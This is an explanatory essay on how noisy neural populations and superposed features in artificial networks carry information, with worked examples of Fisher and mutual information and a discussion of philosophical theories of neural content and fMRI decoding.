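# What noisy, overlapping activity can carry: neural population codes and superposed features in artificial networks

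## Noisy neurons, overlapping features and how their information is measured

A population code is how a group of neurons jointly carries information about a variable, such as wind direction or the tilt of an edge, when each neuron is noisy and responds to a broad range of values. Neuroscientists have several mathematical tools for measuring this information. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language and image models, appear to store more properties of their input than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a reading for one property picks up traces of the others. Both cases raise the question of whether such overlapping activity still carries measurable information about one thing rather than another.

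### One neuron and several

The usual starting point is the tuning curve, which gives a neuron's average response as a function of the stimulus value. In the primary visual cortex (V1), many neurons fire fastest for an edge at one orientation and more slowly as the edge tilts away from it, so their tuning curves are bell-shaped. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that such a neuron may respond equally to two edges tilted by the same angle in opposite directions from its preferred orientation. Even without noise, its firing rate alone would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two edges was present.

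A few more neurons can resolve the ambiguity in one neuron's firing rate. The cricket detects wind direction with four neurons, whose preferred directions are roughly 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each neuron's average rate follows the cosine of the angle between the wind and its preferred direction, and is zero beyond 90 degrees. If the 45-degree neuron fires at half its maximum rate, the wind is 60 degrees to one side or the other, so it comes from either 105 or 345 degrees. The 135-degree neuron distinguishes the two, because it would fire strongly at 105 degrees and be silent at 345. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) reports that these four noisy neurons are enough to estimate wind direction to within a few degrees.

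Noise matters to that result. A tuning curve is an average over many presentations, and on any single presentation the neuron fires somewhat more or less than the curve predicts. A half-maximal response might come from a wind 60 degrees from the neuron's preferred direction, but also from one 50 degrees away if the neuron fired a little less than average, or 70 degrees away if it fired a little more. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) defines a response as noisy if it varies from one trial to the next while the stimulus stays the same, whatever the cause. The variation may come from chemical randomness in the cell or from a fully deterministic effect of other activity unrelated to the stimulus.

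Noise also changes which stimuli a neuron encodes best. Near the peak of a tuning curve, the slope is almost zero, so a small change in the stimulus barely changes the response. The same change has a much larger effect on the steep flanks. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated that at low noise a model neuron with a bell-shaped curve best encodes stimuli about 37 degrees away from its peak, close to where the curve is steepest. When they raised the noise fourfold, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak, because the noise obscured the differences between responses to similar stimuli and only a very high firing rate still stood out.

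Noise is generally not independent across neurons; if it were, adding neurons would average it away. Noise correlation is the tendency of two neurons to vary together across repeats of the same stimulus, so that when one fires more than its average, the other tends to as well. Signal correlation instead describes how their mean responses change with the stimulus. It is positive if the means rise and fall together and negative if one rises while the other falls. Experimenters can remove the noise correlation from a recording by shuffling trials, for instance by pairing neuron A's response on the fifth presentation of a stimulus with neuron B's response on the ninth. Shuffling leaves each neuron's own statistics intact, so comparing the shuffled data with the original shows the correlation's effect.

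### Three ways to put a number on it

Mutual information, written I, is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one variable from learning another. For a stimulus s and a population response r,

I(r; s) = H(s) − H(s | r),

where H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the stimulus is beforehand, and H(s | r) is the average uncertainty that remains once the response is known. With two equally likely stimuli, H(s) is 1 bit. A response that always settles which one occurred carries 1 bit, and a response that points to the right one 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53.

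The definition covers every kind of statistical dependence, linear or not. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke prefer it because it rests on firm axioms and lets them compare many results by a single measure, although they concede that it is often hard to calculate. The information also depends on how often each stimulus occurs. If an experimenter shows one of the two stimuli on 99 trials out of 100, H(s) falls to 0.08 bits, and even a perfectly reliable neuron can carry no more than that. A figure in bits therefore describes both the neurons and the set of stimuli, whether an experimenter chose them or the environment supplied them.

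Fisher information needs no such choice. It describes precision around one stimulus value at a time, and the version in widest use for recordings is linear Fisher information:

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

Here f′ lists the change in each neuron's mean response per unit of stimulus. Σ is the noise covariance matrix, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the shared variation of each pair off it. J grows when the mean responses change more with the stimulus, and shrinks when there is more noise in the direction of that change. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) explains that 1/J equals the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus near the value at which J is calculated. If J is 4 per degree squared, this estimate has a standard deviation of half a degree.

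Unlike I, J depends on the units of the stimulus. Expressing an angle in radians instead of degrees multiplies J by about 3,283. J also misses any differences between responses that don't change their mean. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, describe an extreme case in which two stimuli produce identical mean responses in a pair of neurons, but the noise is positively correlated for one stimulus and negatively for the other. Linear Fisher information is then zero, but I is above zero because the correlations differ. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a more natural example. V1 neurons carry substantial linear information about orientation, but extracting their information about faces would take sophisticated non-linear processing. J for a face variable would therefore be low in V1 and presumably higher in later visual areas.

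The third measure is decoding accuracy. A decoder is any procedure that estimates a variable from activity, whether an experimenter or the network itself carries it out. A simple decoder for the cricket adds up the four neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly its neuron is firing, and takes the direction of the sum. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the decoder's estimate matches the stimulus. This measure is the easiest of the three to understand, but it depends on the decoder as well as the neurons, so a poor result may mean that the activity carries little information about the stimulus or that the decoder is a bad one.

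Accuracy also doesn't measure how the errors are distributed. Suppose a decoder identifies which of four equally likely stimuli was shown, and is right half the time. Its output carries 1 bit about the stimulus if its mistakes always land on one particular neighbour of the true stimulus, but only 0.21 bits if they are spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

When data are limited, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the method. Kanitscheider and colleagues simulated 50 neurons, for which they could compute the true J, and then estimated it from a finite number of trials. A decoder trained on some trials and tested on others underestimated J because it had too little data to find the best weights. Putting the measured means and covariances into the formula without correction overestimated it. With a correction for that bias, the direct estimate was typically within 11 per cent of the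 true value at 250 trials per stimulus. The decoder was typically within 24 per cent at that point and needed 1,000 trials to do as well. The correction assumes roughly bell-shaped noise, and the direct method beats decoding only when there are more trials than neurons, which is often not the case in very large recordings.

Pouget and colleagues remark that a brain almost never has reason to decode a stimulus explicitly, because neural activity feeds into further computations whose results are also population codes. On that account, a decoder is mostly a tool for scientists, and what its success implies about the brain is a separate question.

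### A worked example with two neurons

Two neurons are enough to show why shared noise has no fixed effect. Let each have noise of variance 1, and let their noise correlation be c. The covariance matrix has 1s on the diagonal and c in the other two places, and its inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = 1/(1 − c²) × [1, −c; −c, 1].

Suppose both mean responses rise by 1 for each degree of stimulus, so f′ = (1, 1). Then J = (2 − 2c)/(1 − c²) = 2/(1 + c). Now suppose one response rises while the other falls, so f′ = (1, −1). The sign of the cross term flips, and J = (2 + 2c)/(1 − c²) = 2/(1 − c). With independent noise (c = 0), J = 2 for both pairs. At c = 0.5, J falls to 1.33 for the pair with equal slopes and rises to 4 for the pair with opposite slopes.

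When the two slopes are equal, the best estimate comes from adding the responses, so noise that pushes both neurons up together looks just like a change of stimulus. When the slopes are opposite, the best estimate comes from subtracting one response from the other, which cancels the shared part of the noise. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, use a form of J that extends this to any number of neurons. They split the noise into independent directions, and each direction adds to J the squared length of the part of f′ that lies along it, divided by the noise variance there. With two neurons, the variance is 1 + c along the "both up" direction and 1 − c along the "one up, one down" direction, which gives both formulas.

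The results depend on the slopes. The table also shows how often the best decoder would distinguish two equally likely stimuli one degree apart, assuming Gaussian noise and linear tuning between them.

| Slopes of the two neurons | J, independent noise | J, c = 0.5 | Correct, independent noise | Correct, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 76% | 72% |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 4 | 76% | 84% |
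| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 69% | 72% |
| 3.73 and 1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 97% | 97% |

In the third row, the second neuron is untuned. Its mean response does not change with the stimulus, and it carries no information by itself. Surprisingly, it still raises J by a third, because a decoder can use its activity to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the first neuron's response. In the last row, the harm and the benefit cancel exactly.

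In each row, the tuning curves and variances are the same with and without the correlation, so an experimenter who recorded the neurons one at a time could not tell the two cases apart. Averbeck and colleagues conclude more generally that single-neuron responses alone do not determine how much information a pair encodes. The pair's information therefore cannot be found by adding up the information each neuron carries.

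In *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014) proved part of the pattern for populations of any size. If noise and signal correlations have opposite signs for every pair, linear Fisher information is higher than with independent noise. If they have the same sign for every pair, information is guaranteed to be lower only when the noise correlations are weak. For example, two neurons with slopes of 5 and 1 have a positive signal correlation, but a noise correlation of 0.5, also positive, makes J about 8 per cent higher than independent noise would. In large populations, the shared noise to worry about moves the whole response in the direction that a change of stimulus would. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) calls this noise differential correlations.

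### Features as directions

In an artificial network the activity of a layer is a list of m numbers, one per neuron, which one can picture as a point in a space of m dimensions. A feature is a variable whose value the network stores, usually as the strength of activity along one direction in that space. Typical candidates are "this text is in French" or "this image contains a dog". If feature i has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the layer's activity is the sum

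h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

(The f of a tuning curve and the f of a feature value are unrelated, though both are standard notation.) The idea that high-level properties lie along directions in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than m features in that space has to let some of their directions overlap. A reading along one of these directions then includes a contribution from the others, called interference or cross-talk. Unlike trial-to-trial noise, interference in a deterministic network is the same every time the input is the same.

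*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in a set of features by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other, meaning that the two are not at right angles, and a decoder must exist that recovers the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance. The paper scores recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second condition excludes overlapping directions from which the features' values cannot be recovered.

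*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, two features and one neuron. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the neuron's activity is the first feature minus the second. A decoder can read a positive value as the first feature being on, a negative value as the second being on, and zero as both being off. It is wrong only when both are on, because the activity is then also zero. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, this happens on one input in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for 50 per cent, however rare the features are. Whether this neuron holds two usable features or none therefore depends on the decoder, and the first decoder's good result depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible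 features are active at once.

Overlap between features is easy to confuse with something more innocent. Take two neurons and two features, and give each feature its own neuron, so that the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The first feature lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71), and the activities become

neuron 1 = 0.71 (f₁ − f₂), neuron 2 = 0.71 (f₁ + f₂).

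Each neuron now responds to both features. An experimenter recording from either one would find it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. But the feature directions are still at right angles. Adding the two activities and multiplying by 0.71 recovers f₁ exactly, and subtracting neuron 1's activity from neuron 2's and multiplying by 0.71 recovers f₂. The features don't interfere with each other, so, as Shi and colleagues stress, there is no superposition. Whether single neurons show mixed responses depends on the axes one measures along, but the angles between feature directions do not.

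### About what, and how much

The claim that overlapping activity carries information has two parts, that the information is graded and that it is determinate. Information is graded if a state can carry more or less of it about a variable, and determinate if there is a fact about which variable it concerns. Either can hold without the other. The word "horse" is about horses, but not to a degree measured in bits. A neuron might carry half a bit about the tilt of an edge and nearly as much about anything in the scene that tends to occur with that tilt, with nothing to mark either as what the activity is about.

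The measures above mainly quantify how much information a population carries, and an experimenter must first choose what that information is about. Computing J requires choosing the stimulus variable along which the means change, and computing I requires choosing the variable whose uncertainty is to fall. There are many candidates. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke note that a population may represent an attribute of a stimulus, a hidden event that caused it, or even how probable it is in a given environment. The same difficulty arises with the rotated pair of neurons. The pair stores f₁ and f₂ without loss, but it equally stores their sum in one neuron and their difference in the other, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one description.

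Evidence about how much information activity carries also varies in strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish three claims. The first is that some decoder predicts the feature better with the activity than without it. The second, which is stronger, is that a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature accurately. The third is that changing the feature inside the network changes what the network does. In neuroscience, Kriegeskorte and Wei caution that a tuning curve is a descriptive tool, and that treating it as a mechanism can distract from everything else that drives a neuron.

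Three views of what it takes to carry information build on these differences. On the most permissive view, statistical dependence is enough, so activity carries information about whatever it varies with, even if nothing reads it. A stricter view counts only the information that a decoder can extract, so the amount depends on what that decoder can compute. On the sceptical view, the information belongs to the experimenter's description, because the experimenter picks the variable, the stimuli and the decoder, and the resulting number depends on those choices as well as on the neurons.

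## First view: statistical dependence is enough

The permissive view is based on a property of mutual information. The mutual information between a response and a variable is zero only if the two are independent, meaning that learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Noise and interference from other features lower the mutual information, but not to zero while any dependence remains.

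The neuron whose activity is one feature minus another carries information about both, although the overlap reduces how much it carries about each. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the uncertainty about the first feature is 0.29 bits, and the neuron's activity removes 0.26 bits of it. If each is on half the time, the two cancel far more often, yet the activity still removes half of the 1 bit of uncertainty. By symmetry, the same figures hold for the second feature.

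The permissive view has advantages over an older, much stricter condition. In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, objects that measured probabilities of this kind are never 1, so no recorded neuron would carry information about any stimulus. Dretske's condition also makes error impossible, since a state that carries the information that a horse is present cannot occur when there is no horse.

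The price of dropping the guarantee is that dependence is everywhere. Activity in the eye's photoreceptors makes it more probable that light is striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the animal is awake and that the shops are open, as Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, point out. Graded information is therefore easy to come by. Determinate information needs a way to single out one of these things as what the state represents, which philosophers call its content. (The philosopher Brian Skyrms and Isaac (2018) instead let the content be a list covering every possibility.)

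### Usher's rule

The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a rule for choosing. According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of things with which it has the highest mutual information, whatever happened to cause it on a given occasion. The quantity here is pointwise information, which concerns one state r and one cause s:

log₂ [P(r | s) / P(r)] = log₂ [P(s | r) / P(s)].

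P(r | s) is the probability of the state when the cause is present, and P(s | r) is the probability of the cause when the state occurs. Under the rule, a state represents a cause only if the pair ranks highest in two comparisons. The first compares causes for a fixed state. P(r) is the same for every candidate cause, so it drops out, and the highest-ranked cause is the one with the highest P(r | s). The second compares states for a fixed cause. P(s) drops out for the same reason, so the highest-ranked state is the one with the highest P(s | r).

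Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the two parts with a group of neurons that dogs activate, and that wolves and fat cats sometimes activate too. This group passes the comparison of causes because dogs activate it most reliably. A second group responds to all mammals. Even if dogs activate the second group more reliably than any other animal does, a dog is more likely to be present when the first group is active than when the second is, so only the first group represents dogs.

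This view allows for error, because the first group still represents dogs when a fat cat activates it. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, adds that the represented thing must also be a possible cause of the state, and argues that a noisy brain normally makes some mistakes when sorting things, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

Mistakes can even outnumber correct uses. Usher mentions a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are dangerous, and the animal's alarm state occurs in 90 per cent of dangerous situations and 10 per cent of safe ones. False alarms then outnumber correct ones by 11 to 1. The state still represents danger, because it is nine times as likely to occur in a dangerous situation as in a safe one, and because danger is more probable with the alarm (8 per cent) than without it (0.1 per cent).

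### A worked example

Suppose an animal on a farm meets horses, cows and dogs, one at a time, and the cows are out only at night. At each meeting, it enters one of three internal states. State A is broadly tuned. Horses usually produce it, cows often do and dogs occasionally do. The left half of the table gives the probability of each state for each kind of animal it meets. The right half gives the joint probabilities when half the meetings are with horses, a quarter with cows and a quarter with dogs.

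| State | Given a horse | Given a cow | Given a dog | With a horse | With a cow | With a dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.4000 | 0.1000 | 0.0250 | 0.5250 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0800 | 0.1250 | 0.0025 | 0.2075 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 | 0.2225 | 0.2675 |

The pointwise information between A and horses is log₂ (0.80/0.525), or 0.61 bits. This is the highest value of the three causes, since cows have −0.39 bits and dogs −2.39. A is also the state in which a horse is most probable, at 0.40/0.525, or 76 per cent, against 39 per cent for B and 7 per cent for C. State A therefore represents horses. By the same steps, B represents cows and C represents dogs.

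Now keep the animal's responses as they are and change only how often it meets each kind of animal.

| Horses, cows, dogs | Horse, given A | Horse, given B | What A represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 76% | 39% | Horses |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 20% | 4% | Horses |
| 14%, 2%, 84% | 55% | 55% | Tie between A and B |
| 14%, 1%, 85% | 56% | 62% | Nothing |

In the second row, A still represents horses, even though cows cause 78 per cent of its occurrences, because the comparison of causes uses only the left half of the first table, which base rates do not affect. Usher's summary of the theory, that a concept represents the class most likely to have caused it, might wrongly suggest that A represents cows.

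The comparison of states causes the problem. B hardly ever responds to dogs, so once dogs are common and cows are scarce, B is a better sign of a horse than A is. The two are equally good signs when dogs are 42 times as common as cows. Above that ratio, horses fail the comparison of states, and cows and dogs fail the comparison of causes, so A represents nothing, although nothing in the animal has changed. Artiga and Sebastián object that on such theories, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. Their objection holds for the comparison of states but not for the comparison of causes.

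Artiga and Sebastián's bee example is harder to answer. The dronefly is a harmless insect that resembles the honeybee, and predators avoid both. Suppose each insect produces the predator's avoidance state 60 per cent of the time. The two causes then tie, so on this view the state does not represent bees. If bees evolve to look a little less typical, the state represents droneflies instead. But a predator would have no reason to avoid an insect it represented as harmless food. One might reply that the state represents anything that looks like a bee. Artiga and Sebastián allow that this might be plausible for simple predators, but people can clearly think about bees as such, even in places where most of the insects they call bees are droneflies.

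### The observer, the animal and the decoder

Eliasmith, a philosopher and engineer, connects the two conditional probabilities with two perspectives. A typical experimenter takes the observer's perspective, presenting a known stimulus and recording the responses, which gives P(r | s). An animal has only its neural responses and must work out what is there, so what matters from its perspective is P(s | r). Both come from the same joint distribution:

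P(s, r) = P(r | s) P(s) = P(s | r) P(r).

An experimenter who ignores how often each stimulus occurs in nature will therefore get the animal's side wrong. The two sides can also look quite different. Eliasmith shows this with recordings from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly. The neuron's average response follows an S-shaped curve as the speed of a moving pattern changes, but the best estimate of speed from each response is close to a straight line.

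The choice of perspective also affects the content of a response. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned by 45 degrees, but poor lighting produces a response that usually occurs for a face at 50 degrees. An observer would label the response "45 degrees", but from the animal's perspective the content is 50 degrees and the animal is mistaken.

*Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) develops this view into a theory called the statistical dependence hypothesis. It separates a neural state's referent, the thing the state is about, from its content, the properties the state ascribes to that thing. The referent is the set of causes, excluding the nervous system's own computations, on which the neural responses depend most strongly under all stimulus conditions. Requiring the referent to be a cause rules out coincidences, such as a clock striking twelve whenever someone goes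 to lunch.

The referent of a current state is the cause it statistically depends on most under present conditions, while its content is what it depends on most across all conditions. Error is possible because the two can differ. For example, a quick series of stationary flashes can make the neuron H1 respond as if something were moving. The referent is the flashes, but the content is a velocity.

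Eliasmith identifies the content of neural activity with the properties that a decoder recovers from it. The decoder he uses is the one that minimises the difference between the original signal and the estimate from neural activity, over the whole range of signals. However, one decoder may recover an object's position from a population while another recovers the square of its position from the same population. Eliasmith picks the variable of which all the others are functions, and if that still leaves a choice, the one that belongs to a coherent and useful scientific theory. By these criteria, the content is position rather than position squared.

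Dependence accounts for the graded part of Eliasmith's theory, since a stronger dependence means a more precise representation. Eliasmith argues that representations are better or worse, and that calling them simply right or wrong requires choosing a standard. For example, someone who remembers a dog as black will eventually pick the wrong colour sample if the samples are similar enough. But the determinate part of the theory also draws on causes, decoders and scientific theories, and Eliasmith says that dependence alone is too weak to support a theory of content.

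### Does neuroscience already assign content this way?

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, claims that parts of cognitive neuroscience already follow such a rule without stating it. On this account, a state's content is the item with which it shares the most mutual information, out of a restricted set of candidates. Later parts of the brain must be able to use the state's values, the senses must be able to distinguish the item's values, and the candidates must be relevant to the capacity under study, such as recognising faces.

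Heemskerk's main evidence is that common methods seem to presuppose the rule. One of them, the spike-triggered average, averages the stimuli that came just before a neuron fired. The neuroscientist Randy Gallistel favours mutual information as a clear, quantitative measure. Usher argues for relying on current statistics by citing experiments in which neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex responded to cats and then, after the monkeys were retrained on a new task, to long-legged animals. A theory based on the neurons' history probably implies that they still represent cats, while a statistical theory implies that they now represent long-legged animals.

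The philosopher Nicholas Shea prefers a weaker measure that counts any change in probability. Evolution and learning can exploit weak correlations, and the item with the most mutual information may be too close to the senses to explain why the animal has the state. Heemskerk replies that Shea is explaining why a state came to exist, while neuroscientists often want to explain how a capacity works now. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the rule to explanations of how a capacity works now. If several items tie for the most mutual information, Heemskerk accepts them all as a natural indeterminacy.

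The claim may not accurately describe scientific practice. Eliasmith finds that most researchers record only P(r | s) and label a neuron by whatever drives it, which is half of Usher's rule. Pohl and colleagues (2026) note that, besides dependence, researchers may also show that a response is "functional", meaning that it makes information available to other processes, such as those that produce movement.

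### "Horse" or "horse or cow at night"?

If a state represents whatever causes it, then state A is not mistaken when a cow at night produces it. A means "horse or cow at night", so it is correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is a difficulty for any theory that ties content to causes.

Usher's rule rejects the disjunction "horse or cow" because the probability of A given "horse or cow" is an average of 0.80 for horses and 0.40 for cows, weighted by how common each animal is, so it can never exceed 0.80. But the same reasoning also rules out "horse". If brown horses produce A 90 per cent of the time and other horses do so less often, "brown horse" scores higher than "horse" in the comparison of causes. Unless something restricts the candidates, the rule favours ever narrower contents.

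It also rules out disjunctive contents that seem correct. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of metamers, surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but produce the same response in the eye. Intuitively, a colour state represents either surface, but the slightest difference in probability would make it represent only one.

Heemskerk's rule uses average mutual information between variables, so it can favour the disjunction "horse or cow" over "horse". With the original base rates, A carries 0.23 bits about whether the animal is a horse and 0.19 about whether it is a horse or a cow. If 10 per cent of the animals are horses, 40 per cent cows and 50 per cent dogs, the figures become 0.09 and 0.13. The 0.13 bits are equally about whether the animal is a dog, because any animal on this farm that is neither a horse nor a cow is a dog. Restricting the candidates to those relevant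 to the capacity could exclude the disjunction, but then the restriction excludes it, not the mutual information. Hacohen (2024) argues that no naturalistic theory can settle on one content without subjective considerations, a worry closely tied to the choice of variables.

Eliasmith relies on the phrase "under all stimulus conditions". A cow at night may produce the horse state, but across all conditions, including daylight, the statistical dependence is stronger between cows and the cow state than between cows and the horse state. "Cow at night" is not a legitimate candidate, because it already specifies a condition and so cannot be tested under all conditions.

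The farm example is a difficulty for this reply, because the animal never meets a cow by day. To rule out the disjunction, the dependence would have to include meetings that never happen, and someone must decide which of these to count and how often to assume they occur. Usher suggests assuming a neutral context, in which conditions that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) suggests defining conditions by physical variables such as distance and lighting, or leaving the definition to the sciences that use the term.

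Sometimes a state does represent a disjunction, such as "dog or cat". Eliasmith considers a person who cannot tell dogs from cats under any conditions and calls them all dogs. This person's state represents both, so calling a cat a dog is a mistake by everyone else's standard but not by the person's own. That seems right, and it means the disjunction problem depends partly on what the animal can tell apart.

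### Causes close to the senses

Another problem is determining how far along the causal chain the content lies. A dog affects the brain only through the light, sound and smell that reach the senses. The probability of a state given a dog is therefore an average over the sensory patterns that dogs produce, so at least one of those patterns must make the state at least as probable as a dog does. Average mutual information gives the same result, because a later step in a causal chain can't add information about an earlier one. If statistics alone determine content, the state will tend to represent something nearer the senses than the dog.

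Eliasmith excludes the nervous system's own computations from what a brain state can represent, which rules out neural activity but not the light arriving at the eye. Eliasmith replies that a brain state representing dogs hardly depends on any particular photons, since it persists after they are gone. All the light, sound and smell that dogs ever give off could together be a candidate, but the dog is a far simpler one. The state also leads the brain to ascribe properties, such as being vicious, that make no sense for photons. This reply is persuasive, but it relies partly on simplicity and on how the brain uses the state, not only on statistical dependence. Artiga and Sebastián also note that excluding internal states goes too far, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

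Population codes are also a problem for the comparison of states, because it lets only one state represent a given thing, and neighbouring neurons often have overlapping tuning curves. Treating the population as a single state, as Eliasmith's theory allows, deals with most such cases. But vision and hearing may both track the same moving object, and the rule would still count only the network that indicated the object's path slightly better as representing it. Allowing ties would help only when the probabilities were equal, and it would not distinguish two states that share a content from two that an animal regularly confuses.

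A rule that always picked the right content would still not determine which states are representations. Artiga and Sebastián raise this problem because anything with causes and effects carries information about those causes and effects. Eliasmith imagines a neural state that occurs whenever something blue is in view but that the brain never uses to pick out blue things. An observer could learn from the state that something blue was present, but Eliasmith thinks it would be odd to say that the state means "blue" to the animal.

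## Second view: information counts only for a decoder that can extract it

The second view counts only the information that a decoder can extract. In its stronger form, the decoder must be part of the system itself. Eliasmith gives the example of a neural state that tracks blue things but that the brain never uses. The state carries information about blue on the permissive view, but on the stronger form of the second view it carries no information for the animal if no later stage can decode it.

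### Why a reader might matter

The best argument for this view comes from the retina. Everything the visual system can learn about a scene passes through the retina's output cells, and later processing cannot add to it. If statistical dependence were enough for activity to carry information, the retina would carry at least as much information about faces as any later visual area, and it would be hard to say what those areas contribute. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's *Decoding the Brain* (2017) quotes the neuroscientist David Cox, who concludes that the problem of vision is one of format. The retina's activity contains the information, but not in a form that a later neuron could easily read and use to guide action.

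*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a thermostat in which a temperature gauge sends a current along a wire to a heater. One heater might run for as long as the current flows, another might switch on or off each time a current passes, and a third might respond only to the timing of pulses. A steady current keeps the first heater running but has no effect on the third, so measuring the current alone would not reveal what information the wire carries.

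De-Wit and colleagues distinguish what an experimenter can read from brain activity from what the rest of the cortex can read. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in V1, so an experimenter can find an object's position from a map of the activity. But it is unclear how other brain areas could detect that two V1 neurons lie side by side. DF, a patient with brain damage, still has such a map but is severely impaired at judging the relative positions of objects. Sometimes the experimenter's ability to read the activity is what matters, for instance when doctors use a scan to check whether a patient in a coma is conscious.

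Rathkopf makes another argument in *What kind of information is brain information?* Neuroscientists use information rates to measure how well a neuron performs. An auditory neuron in the frog, for example, carries about 133 bits per second, using 90 per cent of the variability in its firing. Rathkopf argues that if information were only correlation, a high rate would not be a functional capacity, because correlations are everywhere in the brain. This overstates the case, since strong correlations are not everywhere, even if weak ones are.

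Rathkopf also imagines a picture of a puppy with a terrorist's order hidden in the file. The file might carry 2 Mb of information for the modem that downloads it, but only 1 bit ("attack" or "wait") for the person who receives the order. A defender of the permissive view can reply that the first figure measures information about the file's contents and the second measures information about the order, so the file carries both amounts at once. The argument from the retina is stronger because the variable stays the same and only the format changes.

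### The decoder's dictum

Researchers usually can't observe what the rest of the brain extracts from a pattern of activity, so they use their own decoder as a substitute. Ritchie and colleagues call the inference behind this practice the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if an experimenter can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

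Most of their examples use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In a typical experiment, people look at gratings with two different orientations. A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the results and chooses an orientation based on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The experimenter uses some of the trials to set the weights and the rest to test the classifier.

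Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for the dictum as follows. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the stimulus. If the activity is a population code, the brain must have some way to decode it. What the activity represents depends on the information it carries in a format the brain can use. A linear classifier decodes similarly enough to the brain to show which information is in that format.

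A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of neural activity, and a single neuron can combine its inputs in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that if a linear decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron that receives enough of the same activity could read out the same information. Neuroscientists often call such information explicit. They distrust more powerful non-linear decoders as a test for it, because these might extract almost any feature, including ones the brain could not.

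Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false, mainly because experimenters rarely know what information a classifier is using. This is unclear even in V1, which certainly represents orientation. The columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation are about 2 millimetres across in humans, and a typical voxel is larger, so fMRI should blur them together. Classifiers can still decode orientation from fMRI data, and there are at least three competing explanations. Some voxels may happen to sample slightly more neurons with one preference, preferences may vary across V1's map of the visual field, or the classifier may pick up responses to the edges of the stimulus.

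De-Wit and colleagues also argue that linear classifiers are "greedy": they use any combination of responses that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. According to them, a neuron in V2, the next stage after V1, receives input from only a small region of V1, whereas fMRI decoders often combine voxels from all of V1. The decoder may therefore depend on a combination that no V2 neuron could compute.

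Restricting the dictum to the most accurate decoding does not save it. In one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most neurons in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Poor decoding is also unreliable evidence that information is absent. In one part of the macaque brain, fMRI decoding failed to identify individual faces even though single-neuron recordings showed that the area strongly represents them.

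Another defence is to require that the decoded information also predict behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues accept that this is useful evidence, but information in a region can correlate with what the brain uses without the brain using it. For example, V1 activity predicts whether people perceive a certain visual illusion, but perhaps only because early processing affects the later stages that determine the response. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, compares such activity to a medical biomarker, which can reliably indicate a disease without causing it. If one region carries out a process and another is always active at the same time, a decoder can predict the process equally well from either.

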